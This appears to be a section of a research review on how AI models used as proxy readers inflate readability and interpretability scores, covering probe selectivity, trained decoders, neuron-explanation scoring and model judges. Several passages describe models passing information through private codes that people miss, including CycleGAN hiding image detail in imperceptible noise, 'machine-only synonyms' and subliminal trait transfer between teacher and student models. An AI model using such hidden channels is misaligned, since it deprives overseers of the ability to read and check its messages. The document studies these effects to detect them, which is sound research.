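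Dropping grammar doesn't always save money either. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) examined the popular advice to use clipped, ungrammatical language with models. Compressing the models' answers reduced costs, but compressing the prompts raised costs and lowered accuracy across models and datasets. These results and those for BabelTele suggest that a strong model can tolerate a lot of missing grammar, but that the effects on cost and accuracy vary with the method and the task. Score inflation measured on one kind of compressed text is therefore a poor predictor of inflation on other kinds.

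### Ordinary words with an unexpected meaning

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a case in which a message doesn't look strange, so people have no warning that they may not understand it. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, by training only the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. When a prompt asked for the kind of answer the new word describes, the model replied in a single sentence.

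The researchers then asked the model for ten synonyms of the new word. Some suggestions, such as "absence" and "no", seemed odd but possible. Another, "lack", seemed to have even less to do with short answers. They call such a word a machine-only synonym because it affects the model as its description implies but makes no intuitive sense to people. Nobody had trained the model to connect "lack" with brevity, and the researchers found the link only because the new word let them ask about it.

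The experiment therefore gives some support to Korbak and colleagues' concern that a model could give words its own meanings, but it was informal and covered only single words in a small model. It doesn't show that models write whole messages this way. If they did, a readability formula would rate the messages as easy, and people would be confident they had understood them. A test in which readers must recover a known target could still expose the problem, because the model would recover it and people would not.

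### Messages that people read better

Messages can also be images, such as charts, diagrams or handwriting, and people have often been better than models at reading those.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) presented 388 basic visual tasks designed to depend as little as possible on language. Adults scored 94.1 on average. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 49.7, below the level of six-year-olds. If a model like that served as a proxy for people on such tasks, inflation would be about −44 points, and a developer might reject pictures that people understand.

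Haraguchi (2026), in *Shape vs. Context*, found a similar weakness in reading individual characters. The Japanese characters ソ (so) and ン (n) differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. Haraguchi generated a series of 15 shapes that changed gradually from ソ to ン, in ten fonts, and asked 30 people and two models which character each shape was. At the ン end of the series, almost everyone chose ン. Gemini-2.5-Flash chose it less consistently, and GPT-5.1 moved back towards ソ where the shape was clearest.

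GPT-5.1 read an ambiguous character more as people did when it appeared inside a familiar word. About half the people in Haraguchi's study read one shape as *n*, while GPT-5.1 read it as *so* in all ten attempts. When the same shape replaced the *n* in a familiar word, such as the Japanese for "wine", GPT-5.1 mostly chose the reading with *n*, as people did. The models did not match people in every condition, but knowledge of words made up for much of what they missed in the shape. A proxy could therefore do well on whole words and still misread a serial number or an unfamiliar name, where there is no context to help.

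Newer models have overtaken people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (November 2026) includes questions about where objects are in a scene after a movement. On questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, people were right 87% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94%. On questions about thresholds, such as how many objects are near another, people were right 71% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 86%. People had particular trouble when the movement changed the answer. When it changed which object was further away, they were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer would have been correct before the movement.

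These comparisons are only indicative, because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. GPT-6 Astra led people by 7 points on relations and 14 on thresholds. A developer who estimated people's scores by subtracting the average lead from the model's scores would underestimate people on relations and overestimate them on thresholds.

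## Decoders trained to read one representation

A trained decoder learns its code from examples, unlike the models that read BabelTele. It can therefore learn to read messages that would mean nothing to a person or a prompted model. Its success may reflect how well it has learned the code more than how clear the messages are.

### How a private code goes unnoticed

Researchers keep some pairs of messages and targets out of training and test the decoder on them. This held-out test detects a decoder that has only memorised its training examples.

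The test doesn't detect a private code. Suppose a model writes short notes about loan applications, and its notes happen to contain a semicolon whenever the bank approved the loan. A decoder trained on enough notes and their outcomes will learn the pattern. The held-out notes follow it too, so the decoder can score 100% on them, while people who read the notes for their content still have to guess. The researchers see only the decoder's high score.

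A similar case involves CycleGAN, a system that converts pictures from one style to another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded realistic maps and close reconstructions of the original photographs.

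The second network reproduced details that it should have had to invent, since a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The dots reappeared in the reconstruction, even though that part of the map looked solid grey. The networks had not seen this photograph during training, so a held-out test would have counted the reconstruction as a success.

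When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found fine variations in areas that had looked plain. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for people to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changed neighbouring pixels together, did much less harm. The second network was therefore relying mostly on the fine variations, not on the streets and buildings that people see.

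CycleGAN's two networks trained together and could adapt to each other, but a decoder trained alone can also exploit a signal already in the messages. Researchers can look for such a signal by changing the messages in ways that don't matter to people. If they replaced the semicolons in the loan notes with full stops and the decoder's accuracy collapsed, they would know that it had not been reading the notes as people do. This check finds a signal only if researchers think to change the feature that carries it.

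### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much a decoder could achieve through memorisation. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. Their decoders, or probes, read these lists and assigned each word to one of 45 parts of speech.

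For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was randomly labelled a past-tense verb, it was a past-tense verb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

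| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network is also very good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the number of hidden units (the network's internal values) from 1,000 to 10 barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective.

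Measuring selectivity can also change which representation looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which often indicates its part of speech.

The random labels need to preserve the shortcut that worries researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run of the model. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat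 this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### The case for larger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They wanted to measure the Shannon information that an activation R contains about a target T. Nobody can calculate this directly, but a probe gives a lower bound:

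I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's average log loss

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the target without the activation. The two sides differ by the probe's error, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore reject the question of whether the activation encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task. A probe can't learn to predict the target from an activation that contains no information about it.

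They also object to choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table from words to labels, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorising. But memorising is part of knowing a language, and people learn words that way.

If every sentence produces different activations, then in principle someone could work backwards from the activations to the sentence. The activations must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so researchers would learn about the language from a perfect probe but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence of their argument and conclude that future work should measure how easy the information is to extract.

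Their experiments show why ease matters. They compared BERT, which represents words in context, with fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's. But in 6 of the 11 languages, the estimate of that information was slightly lower for BERT, because the probes had limited data to learn from.

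Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They rearranged the same quantities:

the probe's average log loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + the probe's error

A low loss can come from an informative activation or from a probe that has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with a measure from Pimentel and colleagues, which replaces the activations, rather than the labels, with a control version. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two measures were only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz still consider this close agreement because switching between accuracy and log loss within either measure gave correlations that were just as low.

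The two sides are answering different questions. A larger probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, while selectivity indicates whether a particular probe could have scored well by memorising. According to *Conditional probing*, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also from 2020, counts the bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels, so a complicated probe makes the result worse. *Conditional probing* treats the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how a model arranges information. If a linear probe succeeds, for example, the property is available through a weighted sum.

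### Why selectivity is not a human score

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends selectivity and takes a high value as a sign that the activation encodes the property. Even so, people may be unable to read the property from the activation. The linear probe on ELMo was accurate and selective, but people looking at the same lists of numbers could do little better than choose the most common part of speech every time.

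In the loan example, researchers could create a control task by giving each applicant's home town a random outcome. A small decoder that detects semicolons but can't memorise towns would score 100% on the real outcomes and about 50% on the random ones. Its selectivity would be 50 points, which is very high for a yes/no question, even though human readers would still be guessing. Selectivity exposes decoders that memorise, but a decoder may not need to memorise anything to read a private code, because the code can follow a very simple rule.

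Selectivity can also be low when the messages are clear. If every note stated the outcome in plain English, people would score 100%. A large decoder might too, but if it also scored 95% on the control task by memorising the towns, its selectivity would be only 5 points.

The control score also depends on the representation, because representations that make words easy to identify make their random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe. The model scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

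### Three readers of the same activations

Different decoders reading the same activations can disagree about what is readable. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied factual questions that language models got wrong, such as where a person was born, and tested whether the correct answer was still detectable in the model's middle layers. They tested eight models on 500 questions each. An answer counted as readable if its first token scored higher than those of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind.

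| Reader | How it works | Share of failures it found readable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own final step to earlier layers, with no training | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | Learns to convert each earlier layer's activations into the final layer's, without seeing the answers | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | Learns from other questions to distinguish correct answers from decoys | 27.2–30.8% |
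| Random-label probe | Trains in the same way, but with a random candidate marked as correct | 10.0–14.9% |

With eight decoys, guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11%, so the random-label probe did about as well as chance. The trained probe beat the random-label probe by 14 to 21 points in every model, so its success didn't come just from the training procedure or the choice of decoys. This control differs from Hewitt and Liang's because it picks the random answer separately for each question, leaving no consistent label to memorise.

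Which answers counted as readable often depended on the reader. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 358 questions. The logit lens could read the correct answer for 129 of them and the tuned reader for 152, but only 90 were readable by both. All three readers succeeded on 48, and the overlaps that Ruscio and Thompson report imply that at least one succeeded on 211. The share of this model's failures that count as readable is therefore 13% if all three readers must succeed, or 59% if one is enough.

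Ruscio and Thompson therefore always say which reader found an answer readable, and don't treat a successful reading as proof that the model knows or believes the answer. The study had no human readers, so even the 48 answers on which all three readers agreed are not evidence of what people could recover.

### Decoders that share the sender's starting point

A decoder may also benefit from having the same initial weights as the sender, meaning the same parameter values at the start of training. Experiments on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, suggest that two models with the same initial weights can pass on information that other models mostly miss.

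*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any visible reference to owls and trained a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the sequences. The student developed a preference for owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version in which the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in one setting. The share was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training.

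*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) replicates another experiment, which used handwritten digits. The teacher network learned to recognise digits with ten of its outputs and had three spare outputs with no task. The student trained only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs, yet it could then recognise digits. One possible explanation is that shared initial weights give the two networks a common coordinate system, so changes that bring the student's spare outputs closer to the teacher's also bring the rest of the student closer to the teacher.

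*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share their initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradicts this with later experiments in which small models were trained on number sequences. A student passed the test if it preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student without a biased teacher did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed, and the median increase among those that passed was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared starting point was not necessary, but it made the effect much stronger in this experiment. The advantage was not consistent when students learned from the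 teacher's full probabilities instead of its number sequences.

These students acquired a preference and did not have to recover a known target, so the results don't measure inflation. They are still a reason to be careful when building a decoder from a copy of the sender, since it may pick up signals that depend on their shared weights. Training a second decoder from an unrelated model would help check for this. If the second decoder scored much lower despite similar general ability, the first decoder's score would probably depend partly on its being a copy of the sender.

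## Model readers that score explanations of neurons and features

An explanation of a neuron or feature is usually a short English phrase, such as "words related to American football positions". One language model, the explainer, writes the phrase after seeing passages that activate the neuron or feature. A second model scores the phrase by using it to predict when the neuron or feature is active, as in OpenAI's neuron study and the later work on features by Paulo and colleagues.

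A high score does not guarantee that people would predict the feature equally well, even though they can read these phrases too. The proxy may infer more from the phrase than a person would, or it may be able to work out the answers from the test itself, without using the phrase.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the reader predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation with the true responses. In detection, the reader sees whole passages and decides which activate the feature. In fuzzing, the reader sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing partly to save money. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the reader would cost about $600 by detection, $700 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

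The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer misses this condition and writes "the word *stop*". The test consists of two sentences, "Please don't stop singing" and "The bus stop closed". If each word is one token, the true activation might be 10 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other seven words.

In simulation, the reader predicts 10 for both stops and 0 for everything else. The correlation is the covariance of the true and predicted values, divided by the product of their standard deviations:

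9.38 / (3.31 × 4.33) = 0.65

In detection, the reader accepts both sentences and gets one of the two right. In fuzzing, the first sentence has "stop" marked and the second has a randomly chosen word marked, say "bus". The reader accepts the first and rejects the second, so the faulty explanation gets a perfect score.

The reader interpreted the explanation correctly, and a person who trusted it would give the same answers. If the second sentence had been "The bus was late", the explanation would have got a perfect score on all three tests. This matters because many tests use random passages as the inactive ones, and these rarely contain the word in question. EleutherAI describes simulation as biased towards recall, meaning that an explanation's score depends more on covering the cases where the feature is active than on excluding the others.

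*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons for this kind of error and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates.

The tests also require different amounts of skill from the reader. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature with the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". The explanation scored 0.97 in fuzzing, where the reader only had to tell marked links from other marked text. It scored 0.19 in simulation, where the reader had to work out which parts of each link activated the feature.

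### When simulators read worse than people

The early simulators probably made scores too low. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the simulators in OpenAI's study improved with size but had not reached human performance. If people could have made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same explanations, using GPT-4 lowered the scores instead of inflating them.

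This makes the low scores in that study hard to interpret. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. A low score could mean that the explanation was bad, that the neuron had no simple explanation, or that GPT-4 had failed to apply a good one. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so it was weaker than people at both writing and applying explanations.

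That result doesn't show how today's simulators compare with people. A stronger model could match people and then surpass them, even if the explanations stayed the same.

### What people's ratings show

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings for 81 features. People saw an explanation and a passage, and rated the match from 1 ("Explanation not related to the text") to 4 ("Explanation describes the activation of the tokens"). They rated 700 passages, at least five for each feature, and the researchers averaged the ratings by feature. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two cheaper methods that don't ask a model any questions did much worse, at 0.34 and 0.32.

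The three main tests rank features in roughly the same order as people do, but a rank correlation would stay the same if every score were 20 points too high. The people also only judged how well an explanation fitted a passage, whereas the models had to make predictions. Measuring inflation would require people to take the fuzzing or simulation test themselves.

The choice of model also affects the score. Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three readers and reported these median scores:

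| Reader | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Both larger models did better than the smallest one on every test. Claude was ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama only in simulation, the hardest task. The choice of reader may therefore matter less for detection and fuzzing once the reader is fairly capable, although three models are too few to be sure.

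Training a simulator for the task can make a much larger difference. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations from descriptions. They compared it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which they only prompted, on descriptions of 100 neurons written by their own explainer and by a human expert.

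| Who wrote the descriptions | Prompted 70B simulator | Fine-tuned 8B simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer model | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Human expert | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that people can't interpret, and may then give higher scores to less readable descriptions. In their figures, the expert's descriptions gained almost as much as the explainer's, so there is little sign of a code specific to the explainer. But the expert could see the fine-tuned simulator's scores and revise descriptions to raise them, so the expert's descriptions may also be fitted to that simulator. Without human predictions of the activations, nobody can tell how much of the increase is inflation and how much comes from correcting the prompted model's weakness.

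High simulation scores also didn't guarantee that this kind of description was precise. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) took the 10% of Choi and colleagues' descriptions with the best simulation scores and tested them in other ways. These descriptions were only slightly better than average at picking out text that activated the neuron. They were worse on purity, which measures whether the neuron's strongest responses come only from the concept described.

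Puri and colleagues used a language model to rate how clearly a passage expresses a concept, and they looked for the smallest model that could do this well. They judged each model by how closely its ratings matched GPT-4o's, and more capable models matched more closely. On passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the concept, GPT-4o mini gave the same rating 93% of the time and the smallest Llama model 64% of the time. On passages that GPT-4o rated as partly related, even GPT-4o mini matched only 45% of the time. If GPT-4o detects connections that people would miss, this comparison would favour models that detect them too.

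### An explainer and a simulator with a shared code

OpenAI's study used GPT-4 both to write explanations and to read them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) argues that different models should do these two tasks. Otherwise, the explainer might use a code that people can't interpret, or misunderstand a concept, and still get a high score because the model reading the explanation understands it in the same way.

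An explainer might write "formal tone" for a feature that activates on semicolons. If the simulator also connects formal tone with semicolons, it will predict the activations well. A person would look for formal vocabulary and predict them badly, even though the phrase is ordinary English.

Oikarinen and Weng also want simulators to be human-aligned, meaning they predict the activations a person would. They studied neurons that respond to images, and their simulator was a SigLIP model, which measures how well a phrase matches a picture. They adjusted two numbers in the formula that turns this match into a probability, to make the probabilities fit labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The labels included broader categories such as "dog" as well as individual breeds.

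This adjustment corrects a simulator that is too confident or too cautious. It can't correct a misunderstood concept, because the same two numbers apply to every phrase and don't change which of two pictures the model scores higher. The explainer in one version of their method was also a SigLIP model, although a different one, so the two could still have shared mistakes from similar training. Models from different companies could also read one another's dense text in the BabelTele experiment, so choosing an unrelated simulator removes only codes that are specific to one model or family.

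There is some evidence that shared codes weren't a major problem in these early pipelines. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI checked and found that people preferred the explanations that scored higher. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, where the usual reader was Llama 3.1 70B, explanations written by a person had a median simulation score of 0.36, against 0.29 for those written by Llama 3.1 70B itself. We would expect Llama's explanations to score higher if they contained hints that Llama uses and people don't. Neither check rules out a code in some of the explanations. Also, nobody had trained these explainers to raise their scores, and such training could encourage a code.

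### High scores without the explanation

The other kind of error comes from the test items. In October 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of features and their scores. The sample covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 test runs, nearly all by a Gemini or Llama model.

Each run typically had 20 passages that activated the feature and five that didn't. The software had cut most of them to 17 tokens, with the strongest activation in the middle, so the ninth token had the strongest activation in 91.3% of the activating passages. That token was nearly always marked in these passages and almost never marked in the others. A reader could do very well by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without looking at the explanation or even the words.

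Chen scored this rule by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages it accepted and the share of other passages it rejected. The rule scored 0.979 and the language models scored 0.838, where random guessing would score 0.5.

The exact size of this lead is uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, and Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. If the software had instead placed the marks in the inactive passages at random, the rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the models. But a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969 wherever the marks in the inactive passages were, because inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

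The current version of delphi, the program Paulo and colleagues released, has a similar problem. It no longer centres the passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978.

Chen derives a limit on what any such rule can achieve:

highest balanced accuracy from the marks alone = ½ × (1 + TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks in activating and inactive passages. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Copying the marks from activating passages onto inactive ones of the same length would make TV 0, so every rule based only on marks would score 0.5. Chen proposes this remedy but has not tested it.

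### Did the language models use the cues?

Chen's results give no sign that the language models followed the position cue that the ninth-token rule exploits, although the relevant cases are very few. Chen looked for cases in which the rule gave the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three models. In 11 of them, the feature was active but the ninth token had no mark, and the models correctly accepted nine or ten of these. In the other five, the ninth token had a mark but the feature was inactive, and every model correctly rejected all five.

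The number of marks is harder to rule out. The models did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models may have used the extra marks, or features that respond to only a few clear tokens may be easier for both the models and the rule.

A trained reader is more likely to learn such cues, because training rewards anything that helps predict the answer. Chen trained a small model on the Neuronpedia passages for 360 features, then tested it on 100 other features. Given an explanation and a passage, the model predicted which tokens would activate the feature. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. The same kind of model trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of that score. This second model could learn from the words in the passage as well as their position, so not all of the 0.438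 comes from how the software cut the passages.

Chen then prepared new passages in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The small model's score dropped to 0.193. Some larger models still did reasonably well. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Always predicting activity at the single best position scored 0.015.

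Jev had scored higher on the old passages, at 0.478 for the same 49 features, but the two sets also differed in length and in the share of inactive passages. Its rankings of the features on the two sets were fairly similar (rank correlation 0.73). Chen found no proof that the position cue had changed the ranking, but a test on 49 features could have missed a moderate effect.

OpenAI's simulation data contain another cue, because the files list the five passages that activate each neuron most before the random ones. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none in the rest scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 could not have used the cue because it never saw the order of the passages. But the comparison shows that a reader can beat GPT-4's score by knowing which passages activate a neuron,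 without knowing which words do.

### Separating reading skill from cues

A cue can inflate the proxy's score even if the proxy reads explanations no better than people do. Testing both kinds of reader with and without the explanation separates the two effects. In this invented example, the proxy scores 84% and people score 70% in both cases:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Gain from the explanation |
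|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation from cues: proxy | 64% | 84% | 20 points |
| Inflation from cues: people | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Inflation from reading skill: proxy | 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| Inflation from reading skill: people | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

The inflation is 14 points in both cases. In the first, the proxy was already 14 points ahead of people without the explanation, so removing the cues should remove the inflation. In the second, the test items are fine, but the proxy gains 14 points more from the explanation than people can. Changing the passages won't fix that, and researchers would discover it only by testing people.

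People may notice cues too, especially if the marked word is always in the middle. Their score would then rise and the inflation would shrink, even though they understood the explanation no better. So comparing people with the proxy is not enough to show that a test measures the quality of explanations.

Researchers often shuffle explanations instead of removing them, but this can hide a reader's use of other cues. A reader given the wrong explanation may reject tokens that, with no explanation, it would have accepted because of their position. Chen's small model kept only 31% of its score with shuffled explanations, but a model trained without explanations could reach 83%. Chen therefore treats a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats what the best rule that ignores explanations scores on the same items, and if shuffling lowers it to that rule's level or below. This test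 serves a similar purpose to the control tasks for trained decoders, but it doesn't measure whether people could have used the explanation as well as the model did.

### How much the score varies with the test

Scores can also change a great deal for reasons that have nothing to do with the reader. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured consistency as

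variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the test changes. A value near 0 means that repeated scores for one feature differ about as much as scores for different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
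|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

A different collection of texts may change a feature's score for good reason, since a feature that responds to computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. Choosing new passages at random from the same collection shouldn't matter, but it made individual simulation scores almost meaningless. For both simulation and detection, the ten best features on one random selection of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier, with Pythia's average detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections.

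Fuzzing does badly in this table, although it agreed best with people's ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A score that mostly reflects chance can't agree closely with anything, so fuzzing was probably less noisy in their setup. Their main tests used 100 activating and 100 inactive passages for each feature, and larger samples reduce noise.

Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer, Gemini Flash, throughout, so their figures don't measure how scores vary between readers or whether Gemini reads explanations better than people do. A perfectly consistent score could still be too high every time. Their results still matter for measuring inflation because they show why people and the proxy need to see the same passages. If each saw a different random selection, the gap between their scores for a single feature could be mostly due to chance.

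## Asking a model whether a person could read the text

The decoders and simulators described so far try to recover a target themselves, whereas a judge predicts whether people could recover it. In principle this removes inflation, because even a very capable judge can predict that people will fail.

### Reading a sentence and predicting who else could read it

The letters within each word of this sentence are in random order:

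`hTe mtcoietem tpeosnopd hte psiinocetn abcesue fo dnfolgio`

A strong model can restore the scrambled sentence to the original, "The committee postponed the inspection because of flooding", much as GPT-4 did with the scrambled sentences of Cao and colleagues. As a proxy reader, it would then score 100%. If asked whether a person could read the scrambled sentence, the same model should rate it as close to unreadable, since most people would have to work it out word by word. This rating is consistent with the 100% score because it estimates how well people can read the text, while the score measures how well the model can.

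Researchers can check a judge's prediction by testing people. Suppose 20% of adults can restore the sentence within 15 seconds. A proxy that restores it inflates the score by 80 points. A judge that predicts 30% is 10 points too high, and one that predicts 5% is 15 points too low.

To predict whether a person could read a text, a judge needs an accurate picture of human limits, such as which notations people know and how much of a long argument they can remember. It can't reliably infer these limits from how easily it reads the text itself. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) notes that a language model's long-term and short-term memory may far exceed a person's. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) cites studies in which larger models often matched human reading times less well than smaller ones, and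 others in which limiting a model's memory improved the match. A model that still has the whole text available may easily follow a sentence that relies on a detail from ten pages earlier, and may then rate that sentence as easy for everyone.

Asking a model directly about human limits doesn't always help, even when the model can be trained to predict them. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked three models how memorable 2,500 sentences were, then compared the answers with a test in which people had to recognise sentences they had seen before. People did far better with "Does olive oil work for tanning?" than with "We want to make it better." The models' answers were essentially uncorrelated with the test results. After the same models were trained on a quarter of the results, their predictions explained 45% to 49% of the variation among the other sentences.

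People aren't good at predicting their own memory either. In an earlier study that the same paper cites, people's guesses about which sentences were memorable had a correlation of only 0.24 with the test results. Their readability ratings could be similarly unreliable, yet most studies of model judges compare the judges with such ratings rather than with what people recovered.

### Ratings of ordinary prose

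*Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4* (Trott and Rivière, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, on 4,724 short excerpts of fiction and non-fiction. Teachers had compared the excerpts in pairs, and other researchers had turned these comparisons into a readability score for each excerpt. GPT-4 Turbo rated each excerpt from 1 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with those scores.

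GPT-4 Turbo had a correlation of 0.76 with all the human data, while two random halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.63 with each other. The full data are less noisy than either half, so these figures don't show that the model agreed with the teachers better than they agreed among themselves. If each half contained half the judgements, the standard correction for this difference implies that a perfect judge would have had a correlation of about 0.88 with the full data, so GPT-4 Turbo did well but fell short of that level.

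Results were weaker for scientific writing. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) had five open models rate 60 summaries of scientific papers from 1 (requires expert knowledge) to 5 (readable by the general population). They told the models to assume an adult reader and not to use readability formulas. Ratings from the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a correlation of 0.56 with people's average ratings. With so few summaries, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.36 and 0.71. The reported figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers tried three prompts on the same summaries and reported the best.

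All five models did better than all eight formulas in the study. The best formula reached 0.37, and the popular Flesch-Kincaid grade only 0.16. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this was a very serious lung disease. People and models both found the summary fairly readable. Six of the formulas put it at college level or above, probably because they penalised the technical terms and didn't account for the explanation.

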